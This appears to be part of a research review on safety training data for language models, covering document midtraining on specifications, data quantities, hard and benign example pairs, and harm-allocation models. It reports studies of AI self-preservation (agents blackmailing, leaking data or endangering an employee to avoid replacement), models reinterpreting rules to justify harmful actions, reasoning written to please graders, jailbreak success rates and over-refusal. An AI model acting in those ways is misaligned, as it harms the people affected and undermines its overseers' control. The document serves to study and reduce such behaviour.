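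A model's reasoning can also be sound without affecting its answer. In an ablation with 800 harmful requests, Wang and colleagues cut their guidelines down to step-by-step reasoning, removing reflection and the final check. Web jailbreaks then succeeded 30.0% of the time, hardly better than the 31.5% for plain refusals. Adding reflection lowered the rate to 11.0%, and adding the final check lowered it to 4.5%. When asked to help plan a violent protest, one model without the final check gave its own draft the lowest possible safety score and then supplied the plan anyway.

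The model might even write its reasons just to please a grader. Astral Codex Ten compares this to pupils who must reflect on their homework for a grade and write whatever the teacher hopes to read. OpenAI reduces this risk by selecting on the reasoning during supervised fine-tuning but not during reinforcement learning, where the pressure to please a grader is greater. Current models also seem to rely on their written reasoning, since they solve problems less well without it.

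Builders should check that each explanation is sound and that it matches the action. A filter should reject examples whose reasoning identifies a risk that the answer ignores, and examples whose answer is right but whose reasoning isn't supported by the input. The data should also include matched pairs of inputs, one with a valid justification for acting and one with a justification that is tempting but inadequate. For example, if an assistant that pays invoices finds a recorded approval for a $2,000 transfer, it should explain that the approval covers the payment and send it. If it finds only a message calling the payment urgent, it should explain that urgency is not approval, and ask whether the payment is approved.

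## Teaching the written specification through documents

The advice data and deliberative alignment use a model's responses to teach it the reasons for its behavior. Document training can teach those reasons before the model sees any demonstrations, using synthetic articles, reports and stories that describe how it should behave and why. The texts look like ordinary pretraining material, with no user or assistant turns, and the model learns to predict every token in them. If a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety data doesn't cover an input, these documents can change those expectations.

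### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) put this stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their documents discuss a model specification, the same kind of text as Claude's constitution.

To show what the documents can do, the researchers wrote two specifications that contain the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but give different reasons for them. One explains the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which an assistant expresses the cheese preferences.

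The two models generalized differently from the same cheese chats. The affordability model preferred cheaper items on topics such as art, transportation and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats generalized less well.

Examples often fit several rules, and nothing in the examples tells the model which rule produced them. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the problem. For two rules A and B,

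P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both rules predict the examples equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the outcome depends entirely on the model's prior, which documents change. A neural network doesn't literally do this calculation, but the same ambiguity occurs in safety data. An assistant that asks before paying a large invoice may be respecting the owner's limit or just avoiding large payments. A builder can separate the two by adding an example where the assistant makes a large payment that the owner has approved, or by explaining the limit in documents.

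The cheese result has proved hard to reproduce. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the released materials allowed, on six models. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from the chats, or just make it more pro-American or thrifty by themselves. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the effect of interest is

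T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

If the four scores are 60%, 32%, 45% and 30%, the result is 13 points, the part that documents and chats produce only in combination. Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found six clearly positive effects, one marginal effect and five that they couldn't distinguish from zero. In three models, the America documents had a stronger effect without the cheese chats than with them. Each result came from a single training run. The documents clearly influence values, but how well they determine the meaning of an ambiguous example varies a lot between models.

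### From chats to agents

Li and colleagues got larger effects on agentic misalignment tests in which an email agent can avoid replacement by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification for this experiment explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Unlike the tests, the demonstrations were short chats with one user message each.

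| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

These misalignment rates are averages over four training runs. The advantage over demonstrations alone is very large on Qwen2.5 and modest on Qwen3. On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning also did better than training on demonstrations with written reasoning alone. This matters to developers who avoid training on a model's reasoning so that they can still use that reasoning to monitor the model.

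The demonstrations with reasoning follow only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so the table doesn't compare documents with OpenAI's full method. The specification also directly addresses self-preservation, which the tests measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can apply what it learns from documents and chats to work with tools, but it doesn't test harms that the specification leaves out.

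This result has held up better than the cheese experiment. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3. When they repeated the demonstration stage, they got 6% and 10.9%. But they reused the original document-trained weights, so nobody has yet independently repeated the document stage.

### Fewer demonstrations

If the documents have already taught the specification, the builder may need fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while holding the documents at 41 million tokens. Documents plus demonstrations beat demonstrations alone at every size. To reach a similar misalignment rate, the document-trained models needed:

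- about 40 times fewer demonstrations on Qwen2.5-32B
- about 60 times fewer on Qwen3-32B, when the demonstrations had no written reasoning
- about 10 times fewer on Qwen3-32B, when they did

With the largest sets of reasoned demonstrations, Qwen3 showed almost no misalignment, whether or not it had been trained on the documents. The documents may stop helping at that point, or the test may be too easy to show a difference. This experiment used one training run per condition, so the multiples are rough.

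The savings also don't account for the documents. If a demonstration averages 500 tokens, 80,000 demonstrations contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The method is most attractive when good demonstrations are hard to produce, for example because experts must check each one, or when the same documents can support many rounds of fine-tuning.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

A builder writing a specification can explain a few rules or list many detailed ones. Explanations may carry over better to new situations, but detailed rules may cover more cases, and values may be too vague to constrain behavior.

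Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, a second added the reasons for each rule, and a third added enough subrules to match the second in length. They used the same amount of training text for each. Adding either reasons or subrules lowered misalignment on the agent tests.

They also check the models' reasoning for what they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action.

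| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is the most direct test so far of principles against enumeration. Reasons worked better than subrules on one kind of failure, in which agents protect themselves or their goals. Subrules also reduced misalignment, so the result doesn't show that reasons are better overall. The test didn't cover 50 core rules, subrules written for the situations in the test, or a specification with both reasons and subrules. It also covered only situations where a model has an obvious incentive to reinterpret its rules. Subrules might do better on questions with a fixed boundary, such as how much medical detail to give a teenager.

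A later experiment found little benefit from giving reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on five rules. One version received no reasons, another received the constitution's reason for each rule, and the third received loyalty to America as the reason for four of the rules. All three went through document training, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. They scored about equally on tests of misalignment, honesty and ability. None took fewer harmful actions than the original model on the agentic misalignment tests, and two took somewhat more.

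The disagreement may come from the kind of reason given. Li and colleagues explained what each rule was for. In the America version, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting its systems. This reason gives the model a motive to follow the rule but little help in deciding which actions are harmful. The disagreement could also be due to chance, since Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution.

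For now, a builder has good grounds to include both reasons and subrules, and to make the reasons specific enough to determine what to do in a new case. A fair test would give one model 2,000 words of reasons, another 2,000 words of subrules, and a third 1,000 words of each, then test all three on situations chosen by someone who had read none of the specifications.

### Anthropic's constitution and stories

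Kutasov and colleagues used document training to teach Claude's constitution. A large set of documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents did not mention the blackmail tests, so the improvement came from generalization. The remaining rate is still far too high for a released model. Anthropic uses the documents alongside better demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

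Claude wrote the documents through a branching process meant to keep them varied:

1. List about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Divide each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for skepticism about AI progress.
3. Draft several documents for each subtype, with the constitution in view.
4. Have a new instance of Claude check each draft against the constitution and rewrite it.
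5. Score the results and remove those that conflict with the constitution.

Under the instructions, some documents should be neutral or critical, as real commentary would be. Documents may not include invented facts about the outside world, because the model might learn those too. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on a national constitution.

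The researchers also tested whether the document format mattered by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. Their advantage was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mostly from documents and learn how to use facts from chats, so a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach the assistant to make things up.

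Across the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, although a model might memorize it without acting on it. Training on more documents also reduced blackmail, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. That comparison is slightly weakened because the smaller document sets also differed from the larger ones in content.

Stories can describe what a character thinks and feels while making a decision. Many of Anthropic's stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut blackmail and other misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

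### Starting during pretraining

Some researchers have added such material to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using documents about AIs behaving well as about 1% of the training text. When asked to choose between a good action and a bad one, a model trained this way chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added documents. On questions from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most existing text about AI helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the textbook questions. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer needn't train a model from scratch.

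Those documents describe good conduct by AIs, whereas Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed how pretraining text treats harmful subjects. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then applied ordinary safety fine-tuning. Nearly all attacks then failed, regardless of the pretraining data. The models differed in their resistance to attacks after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics.

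| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The moral-education texts are articles about why certain behavior is harmful. Maini and colleagues report that these texts lowered attack success by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 points for the refusal dialogues. This contradicts their statement that moral education brought the largest gain.

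The ablation also doesn't isolate the value of giving reasons. The refusal dialogues already explain why each request is harmful, and the researchers rewrote those dialogues to make the moral-education articles, so the last step mostly repeats the same lessons in another format. A run with an equal amount of extra refusal dialogues would show whether the format matters. The rise to 43.8% is still a warning that a model trained only on safe text may be less prepared for harmful requests.

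### What later training preserves

Document training comes early, so its effects have to last through later training. In a test at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues started reinforcement learning from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had been trained on constitution documents before different kinds of fine-tuning. The document-trained versions kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning on the agent tests, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment. But the reinforcement learning targeted only harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described.

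The benefit in *Alignment Pretraining* also lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the document-trained model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The evaluation still used multiple-choice questions, which are close in content to the documents and unlike real use.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test with the same collection of documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

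On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic chats, the two document-trained copies mostly scored alike, and each did at least as well as the copy without documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests were indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AIs in them behave.

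This is a serious negative result for using stories about well-behaved AIs on their own as a safety measure. It is weaker evidence about teaching a specification, because the documents described invented scenarios and no demonstrations followed them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from combining documents with demonstrations.

Baines and colleagues found that the later training method also matters. They gave a model documents about one of two motives, then trained it on tasks where both motives lead to the same choice. After supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised the share of choices that followed the intended motive by 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the documents and then chose against them.

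Reinforcement learning that rewards breaking the rules weakens what models learned from the documents even more. Khursheed and colleagues found that, under this training, their document-trained models took longer than the original model to start giving harmful answers but ended up giving them about as often. The document-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The model that had learned reasons for its rules did this about as often as the others. The document-trained models kept some good behavior on tasks unlike those in the reinforcement learning, including a lower rate of cheating on short written tasks. The training was deliberately artificial, but the results support Anthropic's doubt that its methods could offset bad rewards.

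### Contradictions and missing demonstrations

Even a few contradictory examples can undo the effect of the documents. Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trade runs, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and the lowest price lead to the same choice.

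On new assignments where the charter and the lowest price favored different crews, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the price model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This matches the cheese result, but in a cleaner setting. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell to 13%, and the price model's fell to 46%.

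Bayesian updating may explain why so few examples can matter. Ambiguous examples leave the odds between two rules unchanged, however many there are, but each contradictory example shifts them. If each one favored the opposite rule by a factor of only 1.1, 164 of them would shift the odds by 1.1^164, or about six million. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but a small share of clear evidence can outweigh a large amount of general description.

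The altered charter model still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as well as the unaltered one, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Contradictory examples had a smaller effect in the agent experiment. Reversing 2% of the demonstrations raised Qwen2.5's misalignment rate from 6% to 31% with the documents, while the rate reached 65% without them. The documents therefore gave some protection against mistakes in the demonstrations, but with 20% reversed, the document-trained model was back at 67%, about where it had started. Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve, but it began at about 50% misalignment, which left little room for the rate to get worse.

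The most important question for coverage is whether a model will follow a rule it has only read about. The shipping charter had seven clauses that could decide an assignment. All seven appeared in the documents, but the demonstrations used only five. For the other two, documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without documents. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions.

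In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught models the rules of an imaginary programming language, "Python 4", and fine-tuned them on demonstrations of half the rules. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other half less often. The demonstrations may have taught them that good code uses only the features shown.

Both settings are artificial, and most conditions had only one training run. Shipping rules also differ from ethical principles, which a model already knows a lot about from pretraining. But in both settings, adding documents only partly extended the demonstrated behavior to inputs that the demonstrations didn't cover.

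### Making documents work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash and tested it on agent tasks, a role-play about delusions, and five-turn conversations with an adversarial auditor. Demonstrations improved results on every safety test. Documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of demonstrations, but the team spent weeks getting the documents to work. Early versions badly damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model that had not yet learned to chat seemed to help.

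Their models could list the intended traits well before reliably showing them in conversation. The team warns that if every document shows a trait in action, the model may learn to show it everywhere. Their best source document explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to act on them. For each synthetic document, they planned which trait to show, how the model's actions would reveal it, and how readers would learn the reason.

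Document training makes the most sense for a builder who controls a model early in training and wants it to follow broad principles in situations too varied to demonstrate. Someone who only fine-tunes finished models will usually get more from better demonstrations. Before adding documents, the builder should search the existing fine-tuning data for examples that contradict the specification. In a set of 100,000 examples, 2,000 contradictory ones (2%) are easy to overlook.

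The builder can describe every rule in the documents, with worked cases, but leave one or two rules out of the demonstrations. If the trained model follows those rules about as often as the others, documents may be enough for similar rules. If the model can recite the omitted rules but doesn't follow them, those rules need their own demonstrations.

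## How much data and in what proportions

The first safety examples for a given kind of input usually remove many failures, and later ones remove few. The gains shrink after anywhere from about a thousand to tens of thousands of examples, depending on both the data and the test.

### A curve that flattens at 1,000 examples

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They used 600 to 1,800 examples from the *TRIDENT* data with jailbreak tactics, and tested each model on 2,000 other prompts from the same data.

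| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Fall per 100 added examples (points) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | – | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 0.45 | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 0.43 | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 0.08 | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 0.03 | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 0.05 | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 0.00 | 12.2% |

Failures fell from 55 with 600 examples to 20 with 1,000 and 14 with 1,800. Each additional 100 examples lowered the unsafe rate by about 0.44 percentage points between 600 and 1,000, but by only about 0.04 points between 1,000 and 1,800. The second drop is small enough to be chance, so more examples may not have helped beyond 1,000.

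### Selecting examples by feature

A small dataset has little room for examples that repeat each other. Li and colleagues selected theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them inactive for any one text. Many features respond to a recognizable subject, such as biological weapons. The selection has three steps:

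1. Run every candidate prompt through the model and record which features activate.
2. Score each feature by how much more often it activates on safety prompts than on ordinary instructions, and keep the features with positive scores.
3. Add prompts one at a time, always taking the one with the most safety features not yet covered, divided by its number of words.

The score is a difference in log-odds:

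score = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

where p and q are the shares of safety prompts and ordinary prompts that activate the feature. Log-odds give rare subjects a chance. Suppose one feature activates on 0.2% of safety prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and another activates on 50% and 40%. The second has a much larger difference in frequency, but it scores only 0.4, while the first scores 3.0. Dividing by length matters because long prompts activate more features. Without that step, the selection favored long jailbreaks, and the unsafe rate on one test was 5.82% instead of 0.55%.

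With 1,200 examples per method, the average unsafe rate over six test sets was 8.9% for this selection method, 12.2% for clustering by meaning and 13.1% for random selection. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to coverage, citing the poor result of a set chosen to cover as few features as possible. But that set averaged 13.2%, about the same as random selection, so coverage may not be the whole explanation. The method also favors short, direct prompts, and testing a random selection of short prompts would show how much this preference contributes to the gain.

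### A later plateau

In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much later plateau with vision-language models. Their dataset contains 53,101 text-and-image requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The table gives averages over eight safety benchmarks and two over-refusal tests.

| Preference examples | Harmless responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90% | 4.06% |
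| 5,000 | 91.35% | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21% | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85% | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73% | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40% | 7.21% |
| 53,101 | 96.89% | 6.26% |

The first 20,000 examples produced about 88% of the safety gain. Over-refusal more than doubled during that period and then fell, so stopping when the safety gains leveled off would have left the model refusing harmless requests at the highest rate. The model may first learn to be wary of sensitive images and only later learn when an image doesn't matter, but the researchers didn't test this.

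Several differences could explain why the two plateaus are so far apart. Wu and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples from the same dataset before the first point on their curve, so their count starts later. They used preference optimization, while Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' requests are also harder to judge, because the same words can be harmful with one image and harmless with another. They also tested on outside benchmarks instead of prompts from the training source.

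What counts as a plateau varies between studies. On the steep part of the vision-language curve, each 100 examples lowered the rate of harmful responses by about 0.04 points. Li and colleagues judged that their own model had essentially converged when it was improving at that pace.

The point at which extra examples stop helping much also depends on the dataset. On one outside set of jailbreak prompts, the model Li and colleagues fine-tuned gave unsafe answers to 1.4% of prompts after training on 2,400 random *TRIDENT* examples and 1.2% after all 19,000. With WildJailbreak, the rate was 33.1% after 2,400 examples and 14.9% after 262,000.

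### Why familiar tests flatten early

A flat curve means more data of the same kind has stopped improving the score on that test. If the test prompts come from the same source as the training data, the curve can flatten while the model still fails often on other kinds of input.

Li and colleagues' finished dataset has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones. In their trials, training on a mixture of that size led to 1.1% unsafe answers and 1.4% over-refusal on prompts from the same sources. The model trained on the finished dataset gave unsafe answers to 12.5% of an outside set of jailbreaks and refused 51.9% of the harmless prompts in one outside test. The tests were scored by different automatic judges, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

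Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a similar gap when they compared two ways of training on the same data. Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the safe response in 86.1% of held-out pairs from the training source after standard DPO and in 88.8% after their method. On three outside benchmarks, it gave harmful responses to 38.1% of requests after standard DPO and 13.3% after their method.

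Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts were much more common in the outside benchmarks, where together they accounted for 39% of the prompts. After standard DPO, the models in the study responded harmfully to 29.7% of requests in those categories and 16.5% of requests in the others. Builders should therefore plot a separate curve for each kind of input, including at least one kind that is absent from training.

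### Better order and fewer useless examples

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a better training order could replace some of the data. They first let the starting model answer each prompt. A pair counted as easy if that answer was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one, and as hard if the reverse was true. They then trained in three stages, from easy to hard. Within a stage, the share of pairs available at step t of T was about

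c(t) = √(t / T)

so half the pairs were available after a quarter of the steps. After each stage, the trained model became the new reference, the model from which DPO discourages large departures.

The table shows average rates of harmful responses on the three outside benchmarks. The last column uses a dataset about four times as large.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, larger dataset |
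|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all data | 23.6% | 32.9% | 58.5% |
| Staged, half the data | 12.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| Staged, three quarters | 10.3% | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Staged, all data | 11.4% | 4.0% | 23.2% |

Staged training on half the data beat standard training on all of it for Llama, and for Qwen with the larger dataset. For Qwen with the smaller dataset, staged training beat standard training when it used three quarters of the data, but not when it used half. Each result comes from one training run.

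Training order explains only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison with three runs per model, a simple easy-to-hard order lowered harmful responses by 4.2 points on average, while the full method lowered them by 13.6. Updating the reference model lets the trained model move further from its starting point, so standard DPO with a weaker constraint might achieve some of the additional reduction.

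A dataset can also teach a model less than its size suggests. Kumar and colleagues kept only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs they took from two popular datasets. In one dataset, 82.2% of the responses marked as better were unsafe, and in the other, 87.2% of the responses marked as worse were safe. According to *DataRx* (2026), adding more examples from one safety dataset made models less safe. With a better dataset, a few examples helped a lot, but larger amounts sometimes raised attack success again. The researchers suspect that the model overfit because the examples covered a narrow range.

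Correctly labeled examples can be useless too if the model already handles them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. For 2,607 prompts, none of the responses was harmful. They trained only on prompts that sometimes succeeded, using the model's own safe responses as targets. Reflection similarly leaves out tasks that Beam already handles reliably from its safety reinforcement learning, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

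### Benign pairs as training data

Hard examples can make over-refusal much worse. Gupta and colleagues trained one model on the harder half of the jailbreaks that sometimes worked. They trained other models on either that half or a random half, alternating the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same style.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Attack success | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
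|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The harmless prompts removed more than half of the added over-refusal but raised attack success by 3 points. Even with equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, the model refused about twice as many harmless jailbreak-style prompts as before training. The hardest half gave lower attack success than a random half but more refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, so the choice between them depends on how serious each error is.

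The model's internal activations help explain why prompts that look harmful need their own examples. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, found that harmless prompts a model wrongly refuses lie between ordinary harmless prompts and harmful ones. In a simplified version of their account, the model refuses when R · a is greater than d, where a is the activation, R is the refusal direction and d is a threshold. The smallest change that prevents a wrong refusal has length

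(R · a − d) / |R|

An ordinary harmless prompt is already below the refusal threshold and needs no change. A benign prompt paired with a harmful one is just above the threshold, so training the model to answer it corrects the boundary directly. In tests on Llama 2, prompts with activations further along the refusal direction needed larger changes (correlation 0.63).

Builders can automatically generate harmless prompts that look risky. In Li and colleagues' method, one model rewrites a harmless request until a safety classifier flags it as risky, and another checks that it is still harmless. Adding 600 of these prompts to 1,200 harmful training examples lowered over-refusal on similar prompts from 12.0% to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 lowered it to 1.4%. The unsafe rate was 0.85% with no harmless examples and 1.10% with 1,200.

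Pairs can be even closer when they include images. A question about the best attachment for shooting a group of people from a distance is harmless with a photograph of a camera but dangerous with one of a rifle. Wu and colleagues made 10,115 such pairs by editing images and keeping the text the same. They edited some images to make the request safe and others to make it unsafe, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which requests were safe. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal worsened when they removed the pairs and their training objective. It also worsened when they kept the objective but replaced one image in each pair with a random crop of the other, which suggests that the change in meaning matters.

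Training on harmful requests alone doesn't always cause over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues' models refused almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but their training started from models that other developers had modified to remove refusals. A model that already refuses too often needs more benign pairs than one that rarely refuses.

### The ratio of harmful to harmless examples

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained two small reasoning models on 8 to 128 harmful prompts and 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as many harmless ones. They used self-distillation, in which each model trains on its own responses and the teacher is a copy of the model with an added instruction to refuse or to help. This method scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in 46 of 48 comparisons, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it is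 insensitive to the mixture.

That conclusion depends on a combined score, which is one minus the average of five rates, three of harmful answers and two of over-refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 60%, and one that answers everything scores 40%. In a related test, the number of harmful prompts stayed at 96 while the number of harmless ones varied from 96 to 960. Qwen3-1.7B's combined score barely changed across these mixtures, averaging 88.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but its refusal rate on jailbreak-style harmless prompts varied widely, averaging 19.0% with a standard deviation of 17.6 points.

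Safety data must also be balanced against general data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives safety a fixed 5% weight in the reinforcement-learning mixture for the safety-trained model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined safety data with three general datasets in turn and found that larger safety gains came with larger losses of general ability. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which documents a small Brazilian Portuguese model, varied the share of general data in safety training from 10% to 60%. The model handled all 16 harmful test prompts safely at shares up to 30% and failed on one or two at higher shares. But 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 17%, so the test is too small to establish a best share.

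These results don't support a universal ratio. Equal numbers of harmful examples and benign pairs are a sensible starting point for the safety portion. The builder can then measure attack success and over-refusal rates separately and use them to adjust the ratio.

### An illustrative allocation model

A simple model shows how to divide a fixed number of examples. All the numbers in it are invented. Each kind of input i has a frequency f and a severity s, which is the harm done by one failure. Its failure rate falls as training data increases:

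p_i = a_i / (1 + m_i / k_i)

where a_i is the failure rate without safety data and k_i is the number of examples that halves it. The effective number of examples, m_i, includes transfer:

m_i = t_i1·n_1 + t_i2·n_2 + t_i3·n_3

Here n_j is the number of examples of kind j, and t_ij is how much each of them is worth to kind i. The expected harm per request is the sum of f_i · s_i · p_i over all kinds. One more example of kind j removes about

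the sum over i of f_i · s_i · t_ij · a_i·k_i / (k_i + m_i)²

and the builder gives the next example to the kind with the largest value.

Suppose a product has three kinds of input, all with a starting failure rate of 60%:

| Kind of input | Frequency | Severity | Examples that halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 80% | 1 | 200 |
| Portuguese chat | 15% | 1 | 200 |
| Email tasks | 5% | 10 | 500 |

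For Portuguese chat, one English example is worth 0.9 Portuguese examples, and for English chat, one Portuguese example is worth 0.5 English examples. Transfer between chat and email tasks is 0.1 in both directions.

The first English example removes about three times as much expected harm as the first email example, so the first 260 or so examples are all English chat. By then, English failures have fallen enough that an email example removes as much expected harm as another English one, and the builder starts adding both. Of 10,000 examples, about 4,700 are English chat and 5,300 are email tasks. None are Portuguese chat, because English examples reduce Portuguese failures almost as well and also help far more users. Dividing the examples in proportion to how often each kind of input occurs would give email tasks only 500, leave their failure rate at 15.4%, and about double the expected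 harm.

The best amounts and proportions depend heavily on transfer, meaning how much examples of one input type help with another. If a chat example were worth half an email example for email tasks, the best number of email examples would fall from 5,300 to about 2,500. Developers can estimate this value with hold-out tests and the failure curves with training runs at two or three sizes, but severity remains a matter of judgment.

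The model leaves out over-refusal. To include it, a builder can add harmless requests that look harmful as another kind of input, count refusal as the failure, and give harmful examples a negative transfer value to that input.

### Average harm or the weakest point

Minimizing expected harm makes sense when requests arrive at roughly known frequencies. An attacker ignores those frequencies and keeps trying until something works.

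Fu and colleagues measured average and worst-case attack success by trying each of 113 human-written jailbreak templates three times on each of 159 harmful requests. For Qwen3-8B, average attack success was 1.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.7% after self-distillation. But at least one attempt succeeded for 90.6% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and 61.6% after self-distillation. A persistent attacker could therefore still get harmful answers to about 98 of the 159 requests from the self-distilled model.

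Averages over benchmarks can also hide a weak point. Wu and colleagues' best version of Qwen2-VL gave harmless responses 96.9% of the time on average but only 85.0% on a jailbreak benchmark.

The invented example shows what happens when the builder focuses on the worst kind of input instead of the average. The builder could minimize the highest failure rate among the kinds of input, or the highest product of failure rate and severity. An attacker seeking the most damage would exploit the kind with the highest product.

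| Quantity to minimize | English, Portuguese and email examples | Failure rates in the same order | Expected harm per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 4,700, 0, 5,300 | 2.2%, 2.4%, 4.8% | 45 |
| Highest failure rate | 2,100, 400, 7,500 | 3.7%, 3.7%, 3.6% | 53 |
| Highest failure rate × severity | 0, 0, 10,000 | 10.0%, 10.0%, 2.9% | 109 |

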